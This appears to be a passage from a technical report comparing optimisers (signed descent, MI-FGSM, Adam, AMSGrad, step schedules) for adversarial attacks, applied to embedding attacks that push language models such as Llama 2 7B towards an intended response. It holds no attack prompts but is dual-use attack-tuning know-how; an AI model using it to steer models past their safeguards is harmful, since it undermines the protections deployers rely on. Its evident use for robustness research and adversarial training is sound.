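If the attack accumulates gradients before taking signs, the large gradient outweighs the next two small ones. If it takes signs first, the size of each gradient has no effect, and the steps grow towards 10α as the signs agree. Only the first method, which MI-FGSM uses, keeps every step the same length as an ordinary signed step. An attacker can therefore compare MI-FGSM with ordinary signed descent at the same α without a difference in step length affecting the result.

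Dong and colleagues also describe a norm-scaled version, which replaces $\operatorname{sign}(m)$ with $m / \lVert m \rVert_2$. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) covers another variant, NI-FGSM, which uses Nesterov momentum. It computes the gradient at the point the perturbation would reach if it moved by the stored momentum alone.

The evidence for MI-FGSM comes mostly from transfer between models. Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, taking ten steps and changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Images made on the Inception v3 classifier fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without. On Inception v3 itself, both methods succeeded 100% of the time, so the test could not show whether momentum helps against the model that supplies the gradients, which is the case that matters for embedding attacks.

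They attribute the improvement to steadier directions, since successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum. Fewer moves then cancel, so the final perturbation is longer in the Euclidean norm, which they say may account for some of the transfer.

Their best decay factor was about 1.0, which makes the momentum term a sum of all past gradients. That would be risky in a long embedding attack. After 100 equal gradients in one direction, it would take 101 in the opposite direction to change the sum's sign, compared with seven when μ = 0.9.

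### Adam

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimiser for training neural networks that keeps two running averages per coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square. In round $t$ it computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \kappa}$$

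The decay rates β₁ and β₂ default to 0.9 and 0.999. The constant κ prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸. Most papers call it ε, but this report uses ε for the perturbation limit. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small, and the divisions in the second line correct for this.

In the first round, $m_1$ is $0.1g$ and $v_1$ is $0.001g^2$. The corrections restore them to $g$ and $g^2$, so the step is $-\alpha g / (|g| + \kappa)$. This is almost exactly a signed step for any coordinate whose gradient is much larger in magnitude than $\kappa$.

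*MineGrad* (2026) gives some idea of how much directional information such a step keeps. It describes a privacy attack that reconstructs a user's training text by matching the direction of a model update to token embeddings. On 32-token texts, the attack recovered 78% of tokens from an Adam update and 79% from a plain one.

When both decay rates are zero, every Adam step has the same form as the first. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that Adam is then signed descent, apart from the constant in the denominator. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) instead derives Adam from the sign function. It starts from the identity $\operatorname{sign}(x) = x / \sqrt{x^2}$ and replaces the numerator and the square with running averages.

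With ordinary decay rates, the relation is looser. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) separates Adam's step into two factors:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}} \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

The first factor is a multiplier for each coordinate that is close to 1 when past gradients agree and close to 0 when they cancel. The second is a signed momentum step, much like MI-FGSM's. The table gives the long-run step lengths for one coordinate, in multiples of α. Both kinds of momentum use a decay of 0.9, and Adam uses its default settings.

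| Rule | Gradient stays at 1 | Gradient stays at 0.01 | Gradient alternates between 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Signed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed momentum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

When the gradient is steady, Adam takes the same step as the signed rule, regardless of the gradient's size. When the gradient alternates in sign, Adam's steps shrink almost to zero, while the signed rules keep taking full-size steps. Kingma and Ba call the ratio $\hat m / \sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio and describe the shorter steps near a minimum as a form of automatic annealing. An attack on a single prompt uses the same loss every round, so alternating gradients usually mean the perturbation is stepping back and forth across a low point in the loss, in which case shorter steps help.

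But the steps can also shrink when the gradients all have the same sign. With β₂ = 0.999, the average of squares covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds. Suppose a coordinate's gradient is 1 for the first 20 rounds of a 200-round attack and 0.01 after that. By the last round, Adam's step is only 3% of α, because the early gradients still make up most of the average in the denominator. Smaller steps help near a minimum, but on a long, gentle slope they slow the attack unnecessarily.

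*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) suggests that signed descent is a better model of Adam than natural gradient descent, which adjusts steps to the geometry of the model's outputs. In its neural network tests, Adam's steps were badly misaligned with natural gradient steps, yet Adam lowered the loss fastest. The paper describes Adam's denominator as a stable normaliser when β₂ is close to 1. That seems right, but a stable denominator also makes the step shrink as the gradient shrinks, unlike a signed step.

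### The stabilising constant

The constant κ looks like a technicality, but it can determine whether Adam behaves like signed descent at all. The first step in a coordinate is $|g| / (|g| + \kappa)$ times α:

| Gradient | First step, κ = 0.0001 | First step, κ = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% of α | almost exactly α |
| 0.001 | 91% | almost exactly α |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.00001 | 9% | 99.9% |
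| 0.000001 | 1% | 99% |

When a coordinate's gradient is far smaller than κ, its first step is close to $-(\alpha/\kappa) g$, which is plain gradient descent with a very large step size. Coordinates with large gradients still take nearly signed steps, so κ reintroduces the differences in gradient size that the division was meant to remove.

Gradients this small are quite possible in embedding attacks. If the gradient over twenty tokens of Llama 2 7B has length 0.1, a typical entry is about 0.00035, and κ = 0.0001 cuts Adam's first step to 78% of α. If the length is 0.01, the first step falls to 26% of α. κ also makes Adam sensitive to whether the code sums or averages the loss over target tokens. For a 20-token target, switching from the sum to the mean divides the gradient by 20. An entry of 0.0002 would become 0.00001, and with κ = 0.0001 its first step would fall from 67% of α to 9%.

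Published settings for Adam vary. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) use Adam to optimise mixtures of tokens. They describe their settings as the defaults, but their hyperparameter list gives epsilon as 0.0001, 10,000 times the default.

The same constant can have different effects because some versions of Adam add it inside the square root. When the gradient is small, a constant of 0.00000001 inside the root has about the same effect as 0.0001 outside it. With a gradient of 0.00001, either one cuts the first step to about 10% of α. A paper that reports α and the decay rates but not the constant and its position omits details that could change the result.

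### What changes in a short attack

Adam's default decay rates come from training runs with many thousands of rounds, but an embedding attack inside adversarial training may have only ten. Over ten rounds, β₂ = 0.999 weights all the squared gradients almost equally, so the denominator is close to their root mean square, and one unusual gradient can distort it.

The bias correction removes the pull towards zero, but an average of two or three gradients is still unreliable. Suppose a coordinate's gradient is 10 in the first round and −0.1 afterwards. In round ten, Adam still moves the coordinate in the original direction, by 0.16α. A signed attack would have reversed direction in the second round. MI-FGSM's division guards against this if all coordinates' gradients shrink together, but Adam has no equivalent because it averages the raw gradients.

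Leaving out the bias correction has a larger effect. With the default rates and a constant gradient, the first step would be 3.2α, and the steps would grow to a peak of 6.6α in round twelve. An attack without the correction would take much longer steps than its stated α. Steps this long can also occur in a correct implementation if a coordinate's gradient stays close to zero for a long time and then becomes large. Kingma and Ba give the maximum in such cases as 3.2α, but that covers only the first large gradient. Further large gradients raise the step to the same 6.6α.

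An attack on a new example should normally start with its averages at zero. If it keeps $m$ from the previous prompt, that prompt's gradients get 90% of the weight in the first step and more than half for six rounds. The round counter $t$ needs resetting too, because clearing only the averages effectively switches off the bias correction and gives the long steps just described. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, reset both the attack embeddings and the optimiser's state for each training example. They ran AdamW, a version of Adam that separates out weight decay, for five or ten steps with α = 0.0005, so each coordinate could move by only about 0.005 in total.

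The extra memory matters much less. Momentum stores one extra number per attacked coordinate, and Adam stores two. For twenty appended vectors in Llama 2 7B, Adam's two averages take about 0.66 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the model's weights take more than 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adam's memory use is therefore no reason to prefer signed steps in an embedding attack, although it is a concern when training the weights.

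### AMSGrad and the failure behind it

Kingma and Ba gave a proof that Adam converges for convex losses. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof and built a simple example in which Adam goes to the worst possible point.

The example has one coordinate, restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, and a loss that changes between rounds. The slope is $C$ in every third round and −1 in the other two, with $C$ greater than 2. The average slope is positive, so −1 is the best point. Adam runs with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For $C$ = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and once the averages settle the steps are as follows, in multiples of α and ignoring the edges of the interval:

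| Rule | Slope 3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Signed | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Adam | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| AMSGrad | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

Adam divides the large gradient by a large number and the small gradients by much smaller ones, so the two small gradients together outweigh the large one and Adam moves in the wrong direction. Signed descent does too, for the same reason.

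AMSGrad, the fix that Reddi and colleagues propose, replaces $v_t$ in the denominator with its running maximum:

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t)$$

This $\hat v$ is a maximum, not Adam's bias-corrected average, so the denominator never falls and the large gradient keeps later steps smaller. In a second test, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, with more typical decay rates of 0.9 and 0.99. Adam again ended at the worst point and AMSGrad at the best.

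Researchers disagree about how much this should worry someone using Adam. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) objects that Reddi and colleagues choose a new example for each pair of decay rates, whereas in practice the problem is given first and the user can then choose rates that suit it. Heilman and Mohanty extend the failure to every fixed pair of rates, with a large slope only slightly above 2. But at Adam's default rates, their formulas give movement in the wrong direction only when the large slope is between 2 and roughly 2.00005. They also observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

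The examples depend on a loss that changes from round to round, so they don't apply directly to an attack on one prompt, which minimises the same loss throughout. They are closer to a universal attack that samples a few prompts per round, where an occasional prompt with a very steep loss could have the same effect as the large slope in the examples. Using the mean gradient over all the prompts avoids this. However, Adam isn't guaranteed to converge even when the loss stays the same. Heilman and Mohanty cite an example by Toint in which Adam with a fixed step size diverges on a smooth function.

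AMSGrad would often make no difference in a short attack. Reddi and colleagues take the maximum of the uncorrected average of squared gradients, which starts at zero and rises as long as new squared gradients exceed it. After ten rounds with β₂ = 0.999, a coordinate's gradient would have to fall to about a tenth of its earlier size before the maximum had any effect.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, apply the same idea to MI-FGSM. They rewrite a signed step as a gradient step with its own step size in each coordinate, $\alpha / |g_i|$, or $\alpha / |m_i|$ with momentum. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks, which they see as one cause of the method's instability over many rounds. Their version never lets the multiplier $1/|m_i|$ rise, so coordinates can take shorter steps as $m_i$ shrinks. Oddly, their published algorithm starts the multiplier at 1,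 even though division by the sum norm usually leaves the entries of $m$ far below 1 in a large image. The multiplier would then stay at 1, and the method would amount to ordinary momentum on normalised gradients. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead would avoid this.

### Adam on language-model inputs

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tests Adam on continuous language-model inputs. It tries to reconstruct a prompt from the model's internal activations, so its loss differs from an attack loss, but it also optimises input vectors through a frozen model. Adam alone was unstable, and an early spike in the loss could disrupt the rest of the run. Combining gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, with a step size that fell along a cosine curve removed the spike and recovered more of the text exactly. Of the starting step sizes tested, from 0.01 to 0.5, the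 best was 0.05. Larger values made faster progress at first but overshot the narrow region around the correct embedding.

The spike fits the concern about unreliable early averages, and clipping would stop one large gradient from dominating them. But the two changes were made at the same time, so it isn't clear which one helped, or whether a smaller constant step size would have been enough.

*GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which reconstructs prompts from a model's outputs, also departs from Adam's defaults. It sets β₂ between 0.995 and 0.997, which shortens the memory of squared gradients from about 1,000 rounds to between 200 and 333. It uses two reset intervals, 50 and 1,500 rounds for most models. Its step sizes range from 0.02 to 0.3 across six models. The largest is for Qwen-2.5-3B, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B uses 0.03. A step size that suits one language model can therefore be ten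 times too small for another, even if Adam's steps don't depend much on the scale of the gradient.

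## Step size, stability and convergence

Researchers often report that signed steps are more stable than the alternatives, including on language models, but "stable" can mean at least three things. A rule may be tolerant, meaning it works over a wide range of step sizes. Its descent may be smooth, meaning the loss falls at nearly every step. Or its success may persist, so an attack that works after 20 steps still works after 200. A rule can have one of these properties without the others. For example, plain gradient descent with a small enough α has the smoothest descent of the five rules but is the least tolerant of a badly chosen α.

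### A bowl with one steep direction

A loss with only two coordinates is enough to show the difference:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$$

The minimum is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (100x, y), so the bowl is 100 times as steep in x as in y. A plain step multiplies x by 1 − 100α and y by 1 − α. If α exceeds 0.02, each step overshoots the minimum in x and lands further from it than before. At α = 0.021, |x| grows by 10% per step and is about 14,000 times its starting value after 100 steps.

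The steep direction therefore limits α, which slows progress in the gentle direction. At α = 0.01, the first step takes x exactly to zero, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and still has 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. The best constant α, about 0.0198, reduces both coordinates to 14% of their starting values after 100 steps.

From (1.005, 1.005), signed steps of 0.01 reduce both coordinates equally and reach (0.005, 0.005) after 100 steps. The perturbation then alternates between (−0.005, −0.005) and (0.005, 0.005) forever. The loss at the starting point is about 51, and the table gives the loss after 100 steps from there.

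| α | Plain | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.0013 |
| 0.03 | diverges | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | diverges | 0.0013, then 0.46 one step later |

Signed descent is more tolerant of a large step size α but less tolerant of a small one, because no coordinate can move further than α times the number of steps. At α = 0.001, 100 steps can move a coordinate by at most 0.1.

In the last row, the loss alternates between 0.0013 and 0.46, so an attack that checked only its final point could succeed with 100 steps and fail with 101. Plain descent at α = 0.01 avoids this problem. It overtakes the signed run after about 300 steps and keeps approaching zero, while the signed run gets no closer.

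### The same bowl, turned by 45 degrees

The bowl suits signed steps because its steep and gentle directions line up with the coordinates. Turning it by 45 degrees gives

$$f(x, y) = 25(x - y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(x + y)^2$$

This is a narrow valley whose floor runs along the line x = y. Plain and norm-scaled descent behave exactly as before, because rotation changes neither the gradient's length nor its direction relative to the valley. Signed descent behaves very differently because it depends on the coordinates.

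The perturbation starts at (1.004, 0.994), slightly to one side of the valley floor, with α = 0.01. Both gradient entries are positive at first, so both coordinates fall by 0.01 per step, and after 50 steps the perturbation is at (0.504, 0.494). The gradient there is (0.999, −0.001). Nearly all of the first entry comes from the valley wall, and the second entry has just turned negative. The next signed step lowers x and raises y by 0.01, moving the perturbation straight across the valley to (0.494, 0.504). The gradient there is (−0.001, 0.999), so the following step returns the perturbation to (0.504, 0.494).

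The run alternates between these two points forever, halfway to the minimum and with a quarter of its starting loss. The gradient always has a component along the valley floor, but taking the signs removes it. A smaller α would help, since in this valley the run can get stuck only where |x + y| ≤ 100α.

Weigand and colleagues prove that this kind of zigzag comes from the size of the steps. As α goes to zero along some sequence of step sizes, repeated signed steps approach a continuous path that lowers the loss as fast as possible while no coordinate moves faster than a fixed speed. Signed descent with a small α is therefore sensible even in a tilted valley, although it may need many steps.

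### What could make signed steps more stable

A signed step has a fixed length, so a steep region of the loss can't move the perturbation far in one step. This is one explanation for the absence of divergence in the table, and it also applies to norm-scaled steps, which have a fixed length too.

A related explanation is that signed steps don't depend on the scale of the gradient. Multiplying the bowl's loss by 1,000 would lower the step-size limit for plain descent from 0.02 to 0.00002 and leave signed descent unchanged. Gradients can differ this much in practice. In AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial on attacking image classifiers, input gradients on a few sample images range in length from 0.003 to 0.000002, so plain descent with one step size would take steps that differ 1,500-fold between images. The tutorial addresses this by normalising the gradient rather than taking its sign.

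Norm-scaled descent shares both properties, so they might explain why signed descent beats plain descent, but not why it would beat norm-scaled descent. A theoretical argument for signed descent has the same limitation. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) compares signed and plain descent on convex (bowl-shaped) losses in the limit of very small steps. Its bound on the remaining loss falls exponentially with time for signed descent, but only in proportion to 1/time for plain descent. The proof relies on the signed path keeping a constant speed while the plain path slows down. A norm-scaled path also keeps a constant speed, so the same argument gives it an exponential bound.

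Only signed steps move every coordinate equally far. This helps on the untilted bowl but causes the stall in the tilted valley. On the bowl, a norm-scaled step as long as the signed step of 0.01 has α = 0.0141. From (1.005, 1.005), the norm-scaled run moves almost entirely along x for about 70 steps, because the gradient points that way. After 100 steps, its y is still 0.55, compared with 0.005 for the signed run.

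Some evidence suggests that moving every coordinate by the same amount helps when training a model's weights. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* keeps the signs of Adam's steps but either shuffles the multipliers between coordinates or replaces them all with their average. On two small image classifiers, both versions performed very similarly to ordinary Adam. Most of Adam's benefit in those tests therefore came from the signs and the overall step size, not from giving each coordinate its own multiplier.

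One advantage of Adam and signed methods in training language models probably doesn't carry over to attacks on a single prompt. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words more slowly than on common ones, and that Adam and signed methods have less of this problem. Their finding concerns weights, which have to fit millions of words of very unequal frequency. An attack on one prompt has a single short target and no comparable imbalance.

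The coordinates may not need to move by exactly equal amounts. *WITCHcraft* (2019), an attack on image classifiers, keeps the signs but draws each coordinate's step size at random between 0 and 2a, so the coordinates move equally only on average. The paper presents the randomness as a way to explore more of the permitted region.

A last explanation is that attacks don't need to reach the minimum. An image attack succeeds once the classifier's answer changes, and *WITCHcraft* stops at that point. An embedding attack succeeds once the model gives the intended response, which may happen well before the loss stops falling. The endless flipping in the first bowl is harmless if a loss of 0.0013 is low enough. This is a good reason not to worry much about imperfect convergence, but it doesn't favour signed steps over norm-scaled ones, because any rule benefits when the threshold for success is easy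 to meet.

### The gradient shrinks as the target becomes likely

The bowl's gradient shrinks because the perturbation approaches a minimum. The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks simply because the attack is succeeding. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_j$ into probabilities $p_j$. For one target token $y$, the input gradient of the attack loss is

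$$\nabla L = (p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \nabla z_j$$

The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so every part of the gradient shrinks towards zero as the target's probability $p_y$ approaches 1. If $p_y$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the logits respond to the input as before, the gradient becomes about ten times smaller.

Suppose the target token has only one rival and the attack can adjust the gap between their logits directly. The slope of the loss with respect to this gap is $-(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the target's probability. With α = 0.1, plain descent needs about 1,000 steps to raise that probability from 50% to 99%, and another 9,000 to reach 99.9%. Signed descent needs 46 steps to reach 99% and 24 more to reach 99.9%.

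Signed steps avoid this slowing, but it helps plain descent settle. Once the attack works, plain descent's steps become tiny and the perturbation stays roughly where it is. A signed attack keeps moving every coordinate by α, including coordinates whose gradients are mostly rounding error. It may therefore move away from a perturbation that worked, so it needs to stop once it succeeds or save its best result. With a target of several tokens, each token's contribution to the gradient shrinks as that token becomes likely, so the least likely tokens dominate the gradient until all of them are likely.

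Signed steps also fail if the gradient becomes small enough. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an image classifier that was extremely confident in its correct answers. Rounding made almost every gradient entry exactly zero, so repeated signed steps did almost nothing and the classifier looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant, which never changes the classifier's answer, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

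That attack was meant to raise the loss on a correct label with a probability near 1, so the gradient vanished at the start. When an attack aims for a chosen label, that label is usually unlikely at first, and the gradient vanishes only near the end. This is still a problem for attackers who want their images to fool other classifiers, since they need to keep optimising well after an image fools the original one. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that with cross-entropy, the gap between the target's logit and the others grows quickly and then levels off. *S4ST* (2024) lists several replacements for cross-entropy, including the plain logit loss $-z_y$, whose gradient doesn't vanish.

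A signed attack ignores the gradient's size unless the gradient rounds to zero. If the logit loss helps such an attack, most of the benefit probably comes from changing the attack's direction rather than from keeping the gradient large, which is the usual explanation for why this loss helps.

### What the theory guarantees

The flipping and the stall both follow from a general inequality. It assumes that the loss is smooth in a particular sense: moving every coordinate by at most $r$ changes the gradient by at most $K_\infty r$, measured in the sum norm. (Most papers write this constant as $L_\infty$.) A signed step then satisfies

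$$L(\delta - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g)) \le L(\delta) - \alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} K_\infty \alpha^2$$

The second term on the right is the decrease in loss predicted by the linear approximation, and the last is the most that curvature can reduce that decrease. The loss must fall if the gradient's sum norm is above $\alpha K_\infty / 2$, but below that the bound doesn't guarantee a decrease.

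*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* gives $K_\infty = a + d + 2|b|$ for a loss with two coordinates, where $a$ and $d$ are the second derivatives in each coordinate and $b$ is the mixed second derivative. $K_\infty$ is 101 for the untilted bowl and 200 for the tilted one. With α = 0.01, the guarantee no longer holds once the gradient's sum norm falls to 0.505 in the untilted bowl and 1.0 in the tilted one. The two runs got stuck at exactly these values, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

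Adding it up over $T$ steps bounds the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_t \rVert_1 \le \frac{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{min}}}{\alpha T} + \frac{\alpha K_\infty}{2}$$

More steps shrink only the first part, while a smaller α shrinks the second part but enlarges the first. An attack with a known number of steps $T$ should therefore use an α proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, which means halving α when the number of steps quadruples. If α falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ during the run, *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* proves that the average gradient goes to zero. The version of signed descent that multiplies each step by the gradient's sum norm converges even with a constant α, because its steps shrink as the gradient does.

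None of this requires a convex loss, but the guarantee is only that the gradient becomes small. That can happen at a poor local minimum, or on a plateau where the attack hasn't succeeded.

#### When signed steps should win

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* also compares the guaranteed improvement from one signed step with that from one plain step, each at its best step size. Let $K_2$ be the smoothness constant in the ordinary Euclidean norm. The ratio of the two guarantees is

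$$\frac{\text{signed}}{\text{plain}} = \cos^2\theta \cdot \frac{d\, K_2}{K_\infty}$$

where θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, call the squared cosine the gradient's density.

The curvature matters as much as the density. $K_\infty$ lies between $K_2$ and $d K_2$, and is close to $K_2$ if the loss curves sharply in a few directions that line up with coordinates. For the untilted bowl, the ratio is 1.98 times the density, so signed steps have the better guarantee when the density is above about a half. For the tilted bowl, the ratio equals the density, which is never more than 1, so signed steps never have the better guarantee.

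For one token of Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, signed steps do better if the gradient resembles Gaussian noise and $K_\infty$ is below about 2,600 times $K_2$. They never do better if a single coordinate dominates the gradient.

The paper tested these conditions on artificial losses with one steep direction and all other directions equally gentle. It ran each method for 100 steps, using the version of signed descent with shrinking steps. Plain descent did much better when the steep direction was only moderately steep and was not aligned with a coordinate axis. Signed descent did better when the direction was very steep and at least roughly aligned with an axis.

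Studies of neural network training have found a few very steep directions and some alignment between the curvature and the weights' coordinates, which could explain why signed methods train networks well. These findings may not carry over to embedding coordinates, which are different variables. The density of an input gradient is easy to measure, but checking whether the curvature aligns with the embedding coordinates takes much more work.

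Bernstein and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because they compare upper bounds, which can be loose. They place more trust in their bounds for identifying when signed steps should perform worse, which is when the curvature is spread over many more coordinates than the gradient. Signed steps then move many coordinates far in sharply curved directions for very little gain.

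Their analysis also covers noisy gradients, such as those in a universal attack that samples a few prompts per step. The chance that an entry of the sampled gradient has the wrong sign is at most its standard deviation divided by its true size. Small entries often have the wrong sign, but a signed attack still gives them full-sized steps.

A fixed smoothness constant may be too strict an assumption for neural networks, so *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* also analyses losses whose curvature can grow with the gradient. On such losses, plain gradient descent can converge arbitrarily slowly, but methods that divide each step by the gradient's norm plus a constant still have a guaranteed convergence rate. This result covers both signed and norm-scaled versions, so it supports fixed-length steps in general.

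### A loss that signed steps cannot minimise

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, built a loss on which signed descent fails at every step size:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = c\,|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

The minimum is at (0, 0). This is a tilted valley again, but with straight walls and a sharp crease for a floor. With c = 0.5, the gradient on one side of the crease is (1.5, −0.5), and on the other it is (−0.5, 1.5). Either way the two entries have opposite signs, so a signed step raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount. A run that starts at (1, 1) stays on the line where the coordinates add up to 2, and its loss never falls below the starting value of 1. (On the crease itself the slope has more than one valid value, and the example uses one of the two just given.)

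Shrinking α doesn't help at a crease, because a crease looks the same at every scale. In the smooth valley, the floor looks flatter close up, so a small enough step can always reach a point where the next update moves both coordinates the same way. Llama 2's layers use smooth functions, so its attack loss has no true creases, but a very narrow valley would behave like one until α became smaller than its width.

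Karimireddy and colleagues then found that sampling could have the same effect on a loss without the crease. Their loss was the sum of two smooth terms, and each step used the gradient of one term chosen at random. Each term's gradient had entries of opposite sign, so signed descent stayed on the same line whatever the step sizes, even though the full gradient would have led it off. Universal attacks that use one prompt at a time could fail in the same way.

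Their remedy, called error feedback, scales the sign vector by the average absolute value of the gradient's entries and adds whatever the signed step left out to the next gradient. For the gradient (1.5, −0.5), the scaled signed step is α(1, −1), which leaves out α(0.5, 0.5), the part pointing along the valley. They prove that signed descent with this correction converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on smooth losses.

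### When more steps make an image attack worse

Tao and colleagues cite this counterexample as the theoretical explanation for why attacks can transfer less well to another model when they take more steps. They ran I-FGSM, the repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, on 1,000 images, using gradients from a ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels. When they tested the resulting images on Inception v3, the attack's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty.

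This comparison changes both the number of steps and the step size, which weakens it as evidence that signed steps are unstable. Tao and colleagues set α to ε/T, where $T$ is the total number of steps, so the two-step attack moved each pixel by 8 levels at a time and the twenty-step attack by 0.8.

It probably also changes the size of the final perturbation. With α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the full limit only if its sign never changes. If the signs were random and independent, a typical pixel would end up 11 levels away after two steps but only 3.6 after twenty. Real signs are more consistent, but any cancelling makes the perturbation smaller, which may itself reduce transfer.

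The ten-step version of the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on ResNet-50, the source model, but only 18.5% of the time when transferred to Inception v3. Tao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which later steps exploit quirks of the source model that other models don't share. An optimiser that reached the minimum exactly could overfit even more.

An embedding attack usually runs against the same model that supplies its gradients, so a drop in transfer to other models doesn't show that signed steps will fail to lower the attack's loss. The closest equivalent to that drop is a universal perturbation that works on the prompts used to find it but fails on new ones. Extra steps could make the perturbation work less well on new prompts for the same reason that they can reduce transfer between models.

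Attacks on a chosen label also seem to behave differently from attacks that accept any wrong answer. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that they need many more steps, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes work in which even I-FGSM, combined with simple transfer methods, transferred well when given enough steps. These results are arguably the better guide to embedding attacks, which aim for a chosen response.

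#### Step sizes that can only fall

Tao and colleagues' remedy gives each coordinate its own multiplier, which never increases. Applied to MI-FGSM, the signed attack with momentum, it increased transfer to Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. Both versions succeeded on every image with ResNet-50. But the new method's starting step size, chosen by a search, was two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's. Success rose with this factor and levelled off above two, so some of the gain may come from longer steps.

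They give less attention to their most relevant experiment for embedding attacks, in which they attacked the image inputs of two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM. The gradients came from each model's own image encoder. On LLaVA-1.5, their method and MI-FGSM both lowered accuracy by 26.4 points in one test, and theirs lowered it by 1.8 points more in the other. On PrismVLM, their method lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 4.6 points more than MI-FGSM. This suggests that falling step sizes can help on the attacked model too, though not always.

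They also prove that the loss at the average of all the perturbations visited approaches the best permitted loss at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt{T})$, so four times as many steps halve the bound on the error. Several conditions make this less useful than it sounds:

- The proof assumes that the loss being maximised is concave, meaning dome-shaped. Tao and colleagues argue that this is mild because the permitted region is small, but smallness doesn't make a function concave. Even for a linear classifier, cross-entropy is convex in the input, which is the opposite. Lowering the loss on a chosen target, as an embedding attack does, would satisfy the condition for a linear model, though not in general for a deep network.
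- The proof uses an α that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, whereas the experiments keep it constant.
- The momentum's decay factor itself has to shrink during the run. At the rate used in the experiments, 0.999 per step, one part of the bound contains a factor of a million, so it can't say much about an attack of ten steps.

If the loss is smooth and the attack uses full gradients, the theory already allows the simpler option of keeping the ordinary signed step and decreasing the step size α over time.

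### Schedules and step halving

A schedule fixes in advance how α changes. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two 100-step schedules from earlier image attacks. One starts α at twice the perturbation limit and divides it by ten at step 60 and again at step 85. The other lowers α along a cosine curve from twice the limit to zero over 50 steps, then repeats. The large early steps cross the permitted region quickly, and the small later ones reduce the bouncing. The paper's own attack returns the best point it found instead of the last one, which further protects against a bad final step.

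*PGD-Imp* (2024) instead uses a schedule to minimise the change needed to fool a classifier. Its step sizes add up to exactly ε, so no pixel can leave the permitted region and the attack doesn't need to clip. For example, with four steps in the proportions 4:3:2:1 and a limit of 8 brightness levels, the steps would be 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 levels.

Not every method decreases the step size. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) increases α over the run and replaces the sign with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that gives small inputs small steps. The paper reports that many accumulated gradients are small in the first three of ten rounds, when full signed steps make the perturbation larger than necessary. Smaller early steps therefore suit an attack that must stay hard to see, but an embedding attack doesn't have that constraint.

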